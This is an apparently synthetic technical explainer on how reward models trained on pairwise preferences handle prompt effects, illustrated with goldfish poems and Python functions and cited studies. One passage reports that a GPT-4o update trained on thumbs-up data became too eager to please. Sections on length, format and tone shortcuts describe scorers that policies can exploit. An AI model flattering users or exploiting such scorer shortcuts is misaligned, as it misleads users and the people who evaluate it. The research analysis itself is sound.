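# What reward models learn from comparisons that do not share a prompt

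## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for two answers to share a prompt?

A reward model, or *scorer*, takes a request to a language model and one answer to it, and returns a single number. Better answers should get higher numbers. The request is called the *prompt*, $x$, and the answer is called the *response*, $y$, so the reward model is a function $r(x, y)$. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good poem or a helpful explanation, but most people can read two poems and say which they like more. The developers collect many such choices, fit a scorer to them, and then use the scorer in place of the people.

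A reward model is usually a language model itself. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard construction, which adds a small linear layer to a trained language model to convert its internal state at the end of the text into one number. The network reads the prompt and response together, so its score can, but need not, depend on how well the response suits the prompt.

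Suppose one user asks for a short poem about a goldfish, and another asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list. Two poems written for the first user share a prompt. The topic and difficulty are the same for both, so whatever makes one better has to be in the poems themselves. A poem and a function answer different prompts, so a person who prefers the poem may be reacting to the requests as much as to the answers.

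### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the best-known accounts of the procedure, as used to build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each is a *same-prompt pair*, which consists of one prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

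The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The assumption is that the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

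Suppose the scorer gives one goldfish poem 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose the first poem about 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. Because the scale has no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores before using them, so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

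Training then adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the annotator chose the poem that scored 2.0, the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator chose the other poem, the loss is about 1.70 and the push on the gap between the scores is about four and a half times as strong (0.82 against 0.18), so surprising choices change the network most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

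This model is harder to apply to individual texts than to chatbots. Public leaderboards use it to estimate each chatbot's strength from a long record of wins and losses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one leaderboard that compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. A goldfish poem typically gets a single comparison, and the scorer also has to rate poems that no annotator has seen. It can only do this by picking up features of the text that went with being preferred in the training data, so its scores depend heavily on which features it picks up.

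### What people do with the scores

The simplest use is *best-of-n* selection. A language model writes, say, four goldfish poems, the scorer rates them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The same method works during training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew four candidate responses at a time from a Meta model and updated the model on the selected one.

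Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of it, called the *reference model*, and penalise the policy for drifting too far from this copy, because the reward model's scores are only reliable on text that resembles its training data.

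Developers also use scorers to filter data. They can keep the highest-scoring part of a large pool of responses to many different prompts and train the next model on it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies this use, mostly with a rule that keeps the top 30 percent. Unlike best-of-n, filtering compares responses to different prompts. Suppose two functions written for one prompt score 3.0 and 2.0, and two poems written for another score 1.5 and 0.5. A filter that keeps two responses keeps both functions. If a second scorer gives each poem 2 more points and scores the functions the same, best-of-n makes the same choices as before, but the filter keeps one poem and one function. The Bradley-Terry loss on same-prompt pairs is identical for the two scorers, so those pairs can't help decide which scorer is right.

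Some developers do without a separate scorer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train the policy directly on same-prompt pairs and, under the Bradley-Terry model, aim at the same optimum as reinforcement learning against a reward model. Their method, DPO, takes the score from the policy itself:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

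Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives it, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely training ties the policy to the reference model. The formula gives the *implicit reward*, which DPO puts into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of $r$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gives the preferred poem twice the reference model's probability and the other poem half, the implicit rewards are about +0.07 and −0.07, so the predicted preference is 0.53. The formula omits a term that depends only on the prompt. This doesn't affect comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, because the term would cancel.

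### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the training label but isn't what the label was meant to measure. Length is the standard example. If the preferred response is the longer one in 80 percent of a dataset's pairs, a scorer that only counts words will order 80 percent of those pairs correctly.

Researchers mostly judge a scorer by its *within-prompt accuracy*, which is how often it orders two responses to the same prompt as people do. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted the same contractors' choices with about 72 percent accuracy. On that measure alone, a word counter with the invented accuracy of 80 percent would look like an excellent reward model, but reinforcement learning would then reward the policy for every extra word.

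Correlation with length is not always a fault, since a longer explanation may be better because it explains more. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell the cases apart. It holds the prompt and the rejected response fixed, changes the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred response while keeping its content, and measures how much the gap between the scores changes. If the model still prefers that response, the length did no harm. The paper also tests a small reward model, trained with the ordinary loss, on a benchmark that sorts pairs by difficulty. The model got 91.3 percent of the easy pairs right, but only 41.3 percent of the hard ones, where surface cues are a poor guide. That is worse than guessing. Giving less weight in training to the pairs most sensitive to such changes raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 50.0 percent, which is an improvement but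 only matches chance.

All of that happened with same-prompt pairs. Sharing a prompt removes differences that come from the prompt, but the two answers can still differ in length, formatting and tone.

### Five kinds of data

Much feedback does not arrive as same-prompt pairs at all. The goldfish poem and the Python function can enter a training set in several ways:

| Kind of data | Example | Where the label comes from |
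|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt pair | Two goldfish poems | An annotator prefers the first |
| Single labelled response | One goldfish poem, with no partner | A user presses thumbs-up |
| Cross-prompt comparison | The poem under its own prompt, the function under its own | An annotator decides which of them answers its prompt better |
| Borrowed negative | The poem and the function, both under the goldfish prompt | The function counts as the bad answer because it belongs to another prompt |
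| Pair with slightly different prompts | A poem written under an instruction to start each sentence with "g", and a poem written without it | The first counts as the better answer to the prompt with the instruction |

Same-prompt pairs are expensive because they come mainly from paid annotators. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, with deliveries typically spread over six weeks. Developers pay for comparisons because they are much easier to make than the alternatives. Even an annotator who can't write a good poem can pick the better of two. Cheaper methods include using a program to check final answers in mathematics and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or using a language model as the judge in other domains. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes today's preference data as noisy, drawn from many places, and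 often reliant on language-model judges.

Single labelled responses come from users who press buttons under an answer. These labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences, and *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to argue for a training method that needs no pairs. They can be hard to interpret, though. Han and colleagues trained a scorer to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would leave a heart on a message. Only about 0.1 percent of messages got one, so the team assembled a million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10 percent. The other 90 percent are labelled 0, which in most cases must mean only that the user did nothing. Other products record whether someone copied or shared a response. These records also mix whether the user liked the response with whether the user bothered to act, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback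 for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains. Companies still use these signals. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, then began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please.

Cross-prompt comparisons are still mostly a research proposal. Sun and colleagues find nothing in the theory that requires the two responses to share a prompt. They also argue that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which should make the annotator's choice more reliable.

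An engineer who already has a dataset of prompts and good responses can create borrowed negatives by shuffling the responses among the prompts and treating each mismatched one as a bad answer. This requires no new writing or judgement.

Developers can also make pairs automatically by changing the prompt slightly, as in Lambert's example of goldfish poems with and without the letter "g". In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) generated one response after a cue for a "harmless" assistant and another after a cue for a "harmful" one, then labelled the first as better without looking at either. They did this partly because human labels are expensive. They also found that two responses to an identical prompt were often too alike for a language model to judge reliably, which made the automatic labels on ordinary pairs very noisy.

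These sources of data differ in which features a scorer can rely on. A scorer can distinguish the poem from the borrowed function by detecting that one of them mentions a goldfish, but that feature is useless in best-of-n selection, where all four candidates mention the goldfish. The hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as recommendations and personal writing, so a scorer could predict them fairly well from the prompt alone and still be of little use for choosing between two poems. In a filter, however, information about the prompt affects which responses are kept, for better or worse. For each kind of data, then, we need to find out which features predict the label and which of those features matter when somebody uses the scorer.

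## What does a shared prompt cancel in the Bradley-Terry model?

A label can only teach a scorer about the parts of the score that affect the label. To see which parts those are, it helps to split the score into three:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

The *prompt effect* $a(x)$ is the part that all responses to a prompt share. The *response effect* $b(y)$ is the part that a response keeps under any prompt. The *fit* $c(x,y)$ depends on both the prompt and the response. If people rate working code more highly than verse, the difference is a prompt effect. A poem about goldfish has good fit with a request for one and poor fit with most other prompts.

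Some of the response effect is worth keeping, because clear writing helps under most prompts and a scorer that gave no credit for it would be worse. Other parts of the effect, such as credit for length alone, are shortcuts.

The split needs a convention, because nothing so far stops us from moving a point from $b$ to $a$, or from putting the whole score into $c$. The usual one comes from the analysis of variance in statistics. Take a pool of prompts and responses, and score every response under every prompt. Then $a(x)$ is the average score under prompt $x$, $b(y)$ is how far the response's own average lies above or below the overall average, and $c(x,y)$ is whatever remains. Here is a small pool with invented scores:

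| | First poem | Second poem | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish prompt | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Python prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The two rows average 1.0 and 3.0, which are the prompt effects. The first poem averages 2.5 against an overall average of 2.0, so its response effect is +0.5. The first function also has a response effect of +0.5, and the other two responses have −0.5. Under the goldfish prompt, the fit is +2.5 for the first poem, +1.5 for the second and −2.0 for each function. Under the Python prompt, each response's fit has the opposite sign.

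These numbers depend on the pool. If we drop the Python prompt, the fit becomes zero, and the whole difference between the poems and the functions becomes a response effect. The split is a way to describe the reward, and a neural network need not store the three parts separately.

### What remains in each label

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a choice from the difference between two scores, so any term that appears in both scores cancels. The table shows this calculation for the pool above.

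| Kind of data | Example | Prompt effect | Response effect | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt pair | First poem against second poem, goldfish prompt | cancels | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Single labelled response | First poem, goldfish prompt | +1.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +4.0 |
| Cross-prompt comparison | First poem under the goldfish prompt against second function under the Python prompt | −2.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
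| Borrowed negative | First poem against second function, both under the goldfish prompt | cancels | +1.0, but balances over the dataset | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| One response under two prompts | First poem under the goldfish prompt against the same poem under the Python prompt | −2.0 | cancels | +5.0 | +3.0 |

In the same-prompt pair, the first poem scores 2.0 points higher, so the model predicts that people choose it 88 percent of the time. Half of that gap comes from the response effect and half from fit, but the label depends only on their sum. A scorer without access to the prompt could predict the same choices by giving the first poem a response effect 2.0 points higher than the second's.

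When a response is labelled on its own, the prompt's contribution to its score does not cancel. The worse of the two functions scores 4.5 under its prompt, while the better of the two poems scores 4.0 under its own. If users press thumbs-up more often for responses with higher scores, a scorer can predict some of those presses just by recognising requests for Python.

In the cross-prompt comparison, the poem has the better response effect and the better fit, but the model still gives it a 62 percent chance of losing because the Python prompt's effect is 2 points higher. An annotator who judges how well each response answers its own prompt may discount some of that difference, but it doesn't cancel algebraically.

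Borrowed negatives put both responses under one prompt, so the prompt effect cancels. The response effect does not cancel within a pair, but it balances across pairs. In the table, the second function is the bad answer to the goldfish prompt, and the response-effect difference is +1.0. Under the Python prompt, the two responses swap roles and the difference is −1.0. More generally, suppose an engineer shuffles a set of responses so that each one serves once as a good answer and once as a bad one. For a scorer with no fit term, $z$ is the gap $b(y_{\text{good}}) - b(y_{\text{bad}})$, and these gaps add up to zero. The loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ is convex (it curves upwards), so its average over the gaps can't be lower than its value at zero, which is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A scorer that gives every response the same number already achieves that average, and only fit can lower it further.

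This argument holds only if the good and bad answers come from the same pool. If the engineer takes the bad answers from a weaker language model, those answers will tend to have lower response effects, and a scorer can reduce its loss by learning to recognise the weaker model's style.

The last row uses the same poem under two prompts. Its length and quality don't change, so only the prompt effect and the fit can explain a difference in score. Lambert's example of poems with and without the letter "g" is slightly different. It compares two poems under the prompt with the instruction, so the prompt effect cancels, as it does in any same-prompt pair.

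### The invariance proof

The cancellation in same-prompt pairs is exact. Take any function $s(x)$ of the prompt alone, add it to a scorer, and call the result $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + s(x)$. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = \big[r(x,y_c)+s(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r)+s(x)\big] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so every pair, and therefore the whole dataset, has the same loss under $r'$ as under $r$. Collecting more such pairs doesn't help distinguish $r$ from $r'$.

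Conversely, if two scorers predict the same choice probabilities for all pairs of responses to a prompt, their gaps must be equal, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. The two scorers then differ by the same amount on every response to that prompt. So perfect knowledge of people's same-prompt preferences would determine the score up to one unknown constant for each prompt. In contrast, a loss on single ratings changes when the score shifts, because it compares the score itself with a target.

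Reinforcement learning is also indifferent to these constants, at least in theory. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known formula for the best policy when training penalises drift from the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding $s(x)$ to the score multiplies both $Z(x)$ and the exponential for every response by $\exp(s(x)/\beta)$, so the policy does not change. Solving the formula for $r$ gives the log-ratio that DPO uses as its implicit reward, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, a prompt-only term that DPO leaves out. DPO's implicit reward still has a level for each prompt, but that level follows from the requirement that probabilities add up to one and does not show which prompt has the better answers.

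The constants matter when someone combines scores from several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained groups of reward models and combined their scores, hoping that the other models would not share one model's mistakes. Suppose one scorer gives the two goldfish poems 4.0 and 2.0, and another gives them 10.0 and 11.0. A cautious developer who takes the lower score for each poem will always use the first scorer's, only because that scorer's level for this prompt is lower. To prevent this, the team added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls the average of each pair towards zero. With both pairs centred, the scores become +1.0 and −1.0 for the first scorer and −0.5 and +0.5 for the second, so the minimum can come from either scorer. But the penalty pulls the average towards zero for every prompt, even one whose answers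 are all bad, so it makes the scorers comparable with one another without establishing how answers to different prompts compare.

Finite data also leave the order of some responses to the same prompt uncertain. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying the random seeds. On the two tasks with preference data, accuracy on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point within each set. Even so, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners out of 16 candidates more than half the time. More same-prompt comparisons could in principle settle these disagreements, but they could never determine the prompt effect.

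### The same cancellation in medicine

Epidemiologists have long relied on this algebra. In a matched case-control study, they pair each person who has a disease (the case) with a similar person who does not (the control), and ask which exposures differ. Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies*, derive the standard analysis. Each matched pair $n$ has its own baseline $\alpha_n$, which covers whatever the two people share, and a person with exposures $u$ has odds of disease $\exp(\alpha_n + u\beta)$, where $\beta$ now stands for the effects of the exposures. Given that exactly one of the two is ill, the probability that it is the person with exposures $u_0$ and not the one with $u_1$ is

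$$\frac{e^{\alpha_n + u_0\beta}}{e^{\alpha_n + u_0\beta} + e^{\alpha_n + u_1\beta}} = \sigma\big((u_0-u_1)\beta\big)$$

The baseline cancels, which leaves a logistic regression without an intercept on the difference between the two people's exposures. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the matched pair in place of the prompt and $\alpha_n$ in place of $a(x)$.

Avalos and colleagues applied the method to prescription drugs and road safety, comparing the medicines each person took just before the event with those the same person took at another time. This cancels anything constant about the person, such as a reckless temperament, but factors that change between the two periods can still bias the comparison, just as a difference in length can when two answers share a prompt.

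A study that matches people by age can't measure the effect of age on the disease, because age is the same within each pair. It can still show whether a drug is more dangerous for older people, because the product of age and drug use differs within a pair. Similarly, a shared prompt cancels the prompt's own effect on the score but not the effect of how well the response fits the prompt, so same-prompt pairs can teach a scorer that rhyme is good in a poem and bad in a Python function.

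Estimating the baselines instead of cancelling them exaggerates $\beta$. Suppose an analyst treats the two members of a pair as separate observations and fits a baseline for each pair. The best-fitting baseline lies halfway between the two members' scores, so the likelihood of the pair becomes $\sigma\big((u_0-u_1)\beta/2\big)^2$. Maximising this gives exactly twice the right $\beta$. Splitting same-prompt pairs into separate good and bad labels, then fitting a free constant for each prompt, would exaggerate the gaps between responses in the same way.

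### What the model assumes about annotators

Sun and colleagues justify applying the Bradley-Terry formula to people comparing two texts by spelling out assumptions that earlier work on reward models had mostly left unstated. They assume that each response has a fixed utility given its prompt, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the one with the higher total. An annotator would therefore always make the same choice on a given pair, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets it. They also assume that the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. The first goldfish poem, with a lead of 2.0, then loses only when the annotator's bias favours the second by more than 2.0, which happens 12 percent of the time.

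The last assumption looks inconsistent once there are three responses, because the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues resolve this by giving each bias its own Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the difference between two independent draws is logistic. If the difference between biases is Gaussian instead, we get Thurstone's 1927 model, which replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal curve. The prompt effect also cancels in that model, because it too uses only the difference.

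A more important assumption is that the biases have the same spread under every prompt. Suppose tastes in poetry vary twice as much as tastes in code, and that two poems and two functions each differ in utility by 2.0. People choose the better function 88 percent of the time, but the better poem only 73 percent of the time. A scorer trained on these choices will learn a gap of 2.0 for the functions and 1.0 for the poems. A shared prompt therefore cancels a constant added to every score under that prompt, but not a change in their scale. The change in scale doesn't affect best-of-n, because the order stays the same, but it does affect reinforcement learning, where larger gaps produce stronger updates.

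The formula also rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, but the model describes them all with $n-1$ free numbers. For example, four answers to one prompt have six pairwise probabilities, which the model describes with three numbers.

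### Islands of comparisons

Even if all of these assumptions hold, estimating the scores requires enough comparisons. The public leaderboard in Section 1 has plenty, with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 per chatbot on average. In reward data, if each response appears in one pair, $N$ responses give only $N/2$ comparisons, while Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of the order of $N \log N$ for estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings. For 100,000 responses, there would be 50,000 comparisons, while the minimum is over a million, ignoring constant factors.

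The pattern of comparisons matters as well as their number. Draw a dot for each prompt-response item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, restates a result from 1957 by Lester Ford. If the items fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, there is "no basis for rating" an item in one group against an item in the other. If comparisons between the groups exist but one group wins all of them, the data fit better and better as that group's scores rise, and no finite set of scores is best. Ford's condition excludes both cases:

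> However we divide the items into two non-empty groups, some item in the second group beats some item in the first at least once.

Equivalently, a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. Once we fix the overall level of the scores, for example by making them add up to zero, a single finite set of scores makes the observed results most probable if and only if this condition holds.

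Same-prompt data fail the condition because no comparison links responses to different prompts. The goldfish poems form one group and the Python functions form another, and a dataset with 33,000 prompts has at least 33,000 separate groups. Ranking nine responses to a prompt, as some of the InstructGPT contractors did, adds comparisons within a group but none between groups. Many groups also fail the condition on their own. If the first poem beat the second in their only comparison, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite.

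A penalty on large scores, which Fang and colleagues mention as a standard remedy, makes the estimated scores finite and unique. But if the penalty is on the squares of the scores, it centres the scores in each group of responses linked by comparisons on zero, so each group's average score is again set by convention, not by the data.

Comparisons between islands would supply information, and an analogy with electrical circuits helps show how much. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats each comparison as a one-unit resistor. Its bound on the error in the estimated gap between two items has two terms. One grows with the square root of the total resistance between the items, and the other shrinks as the whole network becomes better connected. If a single comparison joins the poems to the functions, the resistance between any poem and any function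 is at least 1, however thoroughly annotators have compared the poems with each other. A hundred comparisons between the same poem and function would reduce the resistance between those two items to 0.01. If no comparison joins the poems to the functions, the resistance is infinite. The theorem requires a much better connected network than reward data provide, so it serves only as an illustration here.

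Reward models work because they score items by their features, as sports analysts do when they rate a new team by its players or funding. In the account by Sun and colleagues, the features are an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces from the prompt and response, and a neural network learns to turn the embedding into a score. Comparisons that have no items in common therefore still train the same network. When the same features appear in the preferred item in some pairs and the rejected item in others, they also keep the gaps between scores from growing without limit.

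Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, such a network recovers the true scores up to a single additive constant. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, however, the invariance proof implies that the scores can be recovered only up to a separate constant for each prompt. The data then determine the score differences within each prompt, but each prompt's overall score level depends on how the network generalises.

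Suppose a linear scorer adds up weights for features of the prompt, features of the response, and combinations of the two. In a same-prompt pair, the prompt features are identical on both sides and cancel, so the comparison doesn't affect their weights. Those weights keep their initial values, or shrink to zero if training penalises large weights. Training does change the weights on response features, and these apply to responses to every prompt. If the scorer learns from pairs of poems that clarity is worth a point, it will also add that point to the score of a clear Python function, and a prompt whose answers are mostly clear will rise relative to the others. That may well be correct, but no annotator has compared the two prompts.

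A large neural network does not keep these weights separate. Two wordings of the goldfish request produce similar embeddings, so a smooth network gives a poem nearly the same score under both, and the two islands end up at about the same level. The embeddings of the goldfish and Python requests are much further apart. Because prompt and response pass through the same layers, each update that widens the gap between two poems can also raise or lower all the poems relative to all the functions, and the training loss does not correct this shift.

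## How far do reward models trained on same-prompt pairs use the prompt?

When two responses share a prompt, a scorer can't lower its loss by recognising easy or popular requests, because the prompt effect cancels. But it may still reach a low loss without using the prompt at all. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different training pairs typically contain different responses, because there are so many possible texts. A scorer could therefore give +3 to every preferred response and −3 to every rejected one, whatever the prompts. Every gap would be 6, and the Bradley-Terry loss would be about 0.002.

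A scorer that only memorised the training texts would fail on new ones. But preferred responses often share features, such as length, and a scorer that relies on those features can also do well on new pairs from the same source.

A scorer would have to use the prompt to fit the data if the same two responses appeared under two prompts with opposite labels. Suppose one user asks for a goldfish poem that rhymes, another asks for one that doesn't, and both compare the same two poems, one rhyming and one in free verse. A scorer that doesn't see the prompt gives the same gap $z$ both times, so its average loss on the two pairs can't be lower than $\log 2$, the loss from guessing. Ordinary preference datasets contain few such cases.

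### Length, format and tone

A reward model trained on same-prompt pairs can still learn shortcuts in the response itself, such as length or an agreeable tone. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) explains that these are easy to miss because they also predict the label in held-out pairs from the same source, so the model's accuracy drops only on data where that link is gone. The paper's remedy penalises any correlation between the scores in a training batch and measured shortcuts such as length, so someone must list the shortcuts in advance.

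A reward model can learn a format shortcut from a small part of its training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added false pairs to a set of 71,600 preference pairs. In 0.7 percent of the training pairs, a response in bold type beat the identical text without it, and in another 1.4 percent, a response formatted as a list beat the same text without the list formatting. Filtering out format-biased pairs removed only part of the resulting bias and substantially lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which scorers order two responses to the same prompt.

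Tone can mislead a reward model even when responses are nearly equal in length. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that pairs each good response with flawed versions of it. In the legal and compliance questions, the flawed versions are on average 1 percent longer than the originals. One kind of flawed version omits caveats that the answer needed. Eight open reward models preferred the original to this kind between 21 and 77 percent of the time, depending on the model.

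Whether a pair teaches a shortcut also depends on what the scorer has already learned. *DynaCF* gives less weight to pairs that are sensitive to surface changes. When Liu and colleagues measured that sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs of their benchmark was 2.8 points lower than with ordinary training. The improvement described in Section 1 appeared only when they measured sensitivity throughout training.

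### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested how much QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, relies on the prompt, using two datasets from its own training. They computed the difference in score between the two responses in each pair under the original prompt, then replaced that prompt with random ones from the same dataset. The differences stayed centred near their original values, so the model's preference depended mostly on the responses themselves.

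As Section 2 showed, however, the gap between two scores stays the same when both change equally. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the scores themselves by placing each response under four random prompts from other responses. For five open reward models, the average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. A response scored higher under its own prompt than under all four wrong ones 88 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Even prompts on a related subject that asked for something else lowered the scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations.

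These results are compatible with the swap test, although the two papers used different models. A scorer may give a large bonus to any response that matches its prompt, but two ordinary responses to the same prompt both get the bonus, so it hardly affects the choice between them. The bonus can appear without mismatched training examples. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a small model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 6,667 same-prompt pairs, and its scores still fell by about 2.0 standard deviations when responses were paired with the wrong prompts. The loss does not require this bonus, so the bonus probably comes from the underlying language model.

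### Removing the prompt

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question altogether. They used scorers to pick one of several solutions to a maths problem, first with the question intact, then without it, and then with a question from another problem. The table gives average accuracy over four maths benchmarks:

| Model that writes the solutions | Scorer | One solution, no selection | Question intact | Question removed | Wrong question |
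|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Removing the question barely hurt the Skywork scorer. The paper also calls the Llama scorer's loss minor, but at 3.0 points it was more than a quarter of the gain from selection. Substituting a wrong question did far more damage, removing nearly all of the gain for both scorers. In a separate test, changing the numbers in the question moved the scores even more than swapping the question did. These scorers therefore use the question when it is present, and they give lower scores to solutions that contradict it.

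Xu and colleagues tested scorers trained on correctness labels rather than preference pairs, so their results apply to ordinary reward models only by analogy. But the results show why removing the prompt is a weak test of whether a scorer uses it. A maths solution usually restates the quantities in the problem, just as a poem about a goldfish reveals most of the request, so a scorer can infer much of the prompt from the response and judge the fit from that.

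An unchanged gap is also sometimes correct, because some of the response effect is real quality. If one Python function runs and the other crashes, the first is better under almost any request for that function. If the prompt instead asks for a poem about goldfish, neither function is an answer, and it isn't clear what the right gap would be. Swapping the prompt exposes an error only if the new prompt would change which response people prefer, and random prompts seldom do. *RMGAP* (2026) tests such cases directly, with a benchmark in which the best of four responses changes with the preference stated in the prompt.

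Another test gives the scorer a good response to the prompt and a response that answers a related but different prompt. The *HARVE* benchmark of Liu and colleagues includes a set of such pairs. The eight reward models tested on it chose the response to the actual prompt between 47 and 92 percent of the time, and four scored below 55 percent. Scorers that easily detect a random prompt can thus still miss a response that is slightly off the subject. Size alone doesn't explain which ones do, since two models with 8 billion parameters each scored 92 and 54 percent.

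### Splitting the gap

Mao and colleagues split each score gap into a *prompt-free* part, which depends only on the two responses, and a *prompt-related* part, which also depends on the prompt. These correspond, respectively, to the differences in response effect and fit from Section 2.

Averaging each response's score over prompts would be a simple way to get the prompt-free part, but they reject it with a counterexample. Suppose one response scores 1,000,000 under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, while another scores 0 under that one prompt and 1 under the rest. The first averages 1,000 and the second averages 0.999, although the second is better under 999 prompts in a thousand.

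They therefore average predicted preferences instead of scores. Write $\Delta r(x)$ for the gap between two responses under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap is the number $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1, y_2)}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting $d$ leaves a part that favours neither response until the prompt is known. The derivation, which comes from information theory, requires that a preference drawn from this prompt-related part carry no information about the preference the scorer would have without knowing the prompt. An infinitely large gap in one part, cancelled by an infinitely negative gap in the other, would meet this condition but would be uninformative. To exclude that case, Mao and colleagues also make the prompt-related preference as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset, and prove that the equation above gives the best solution.

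The left side falls steadily as $d$ rises, so a binary search can solve for $d$ without training another model. In the pool from Section 2, the two goldfish poems differ by 2.0 under the goldfish prompt and by 0 under the Python prompt. With the prompts weighted equally, a search between −4 and 4 starts at 0, where the average preference is 0.69. That is too high, so the search moves to the upper half and tries 2, where the average is 0.31, which is too low. It then tries 1, where the average is exactly one half. The prompt-free gap is therefore 1.0, and the remaining 1.0 under the goldfish prompt is prompt-related, which matches the split in Section 2. With more prompts or unequal weights, the two methods can give different answers.

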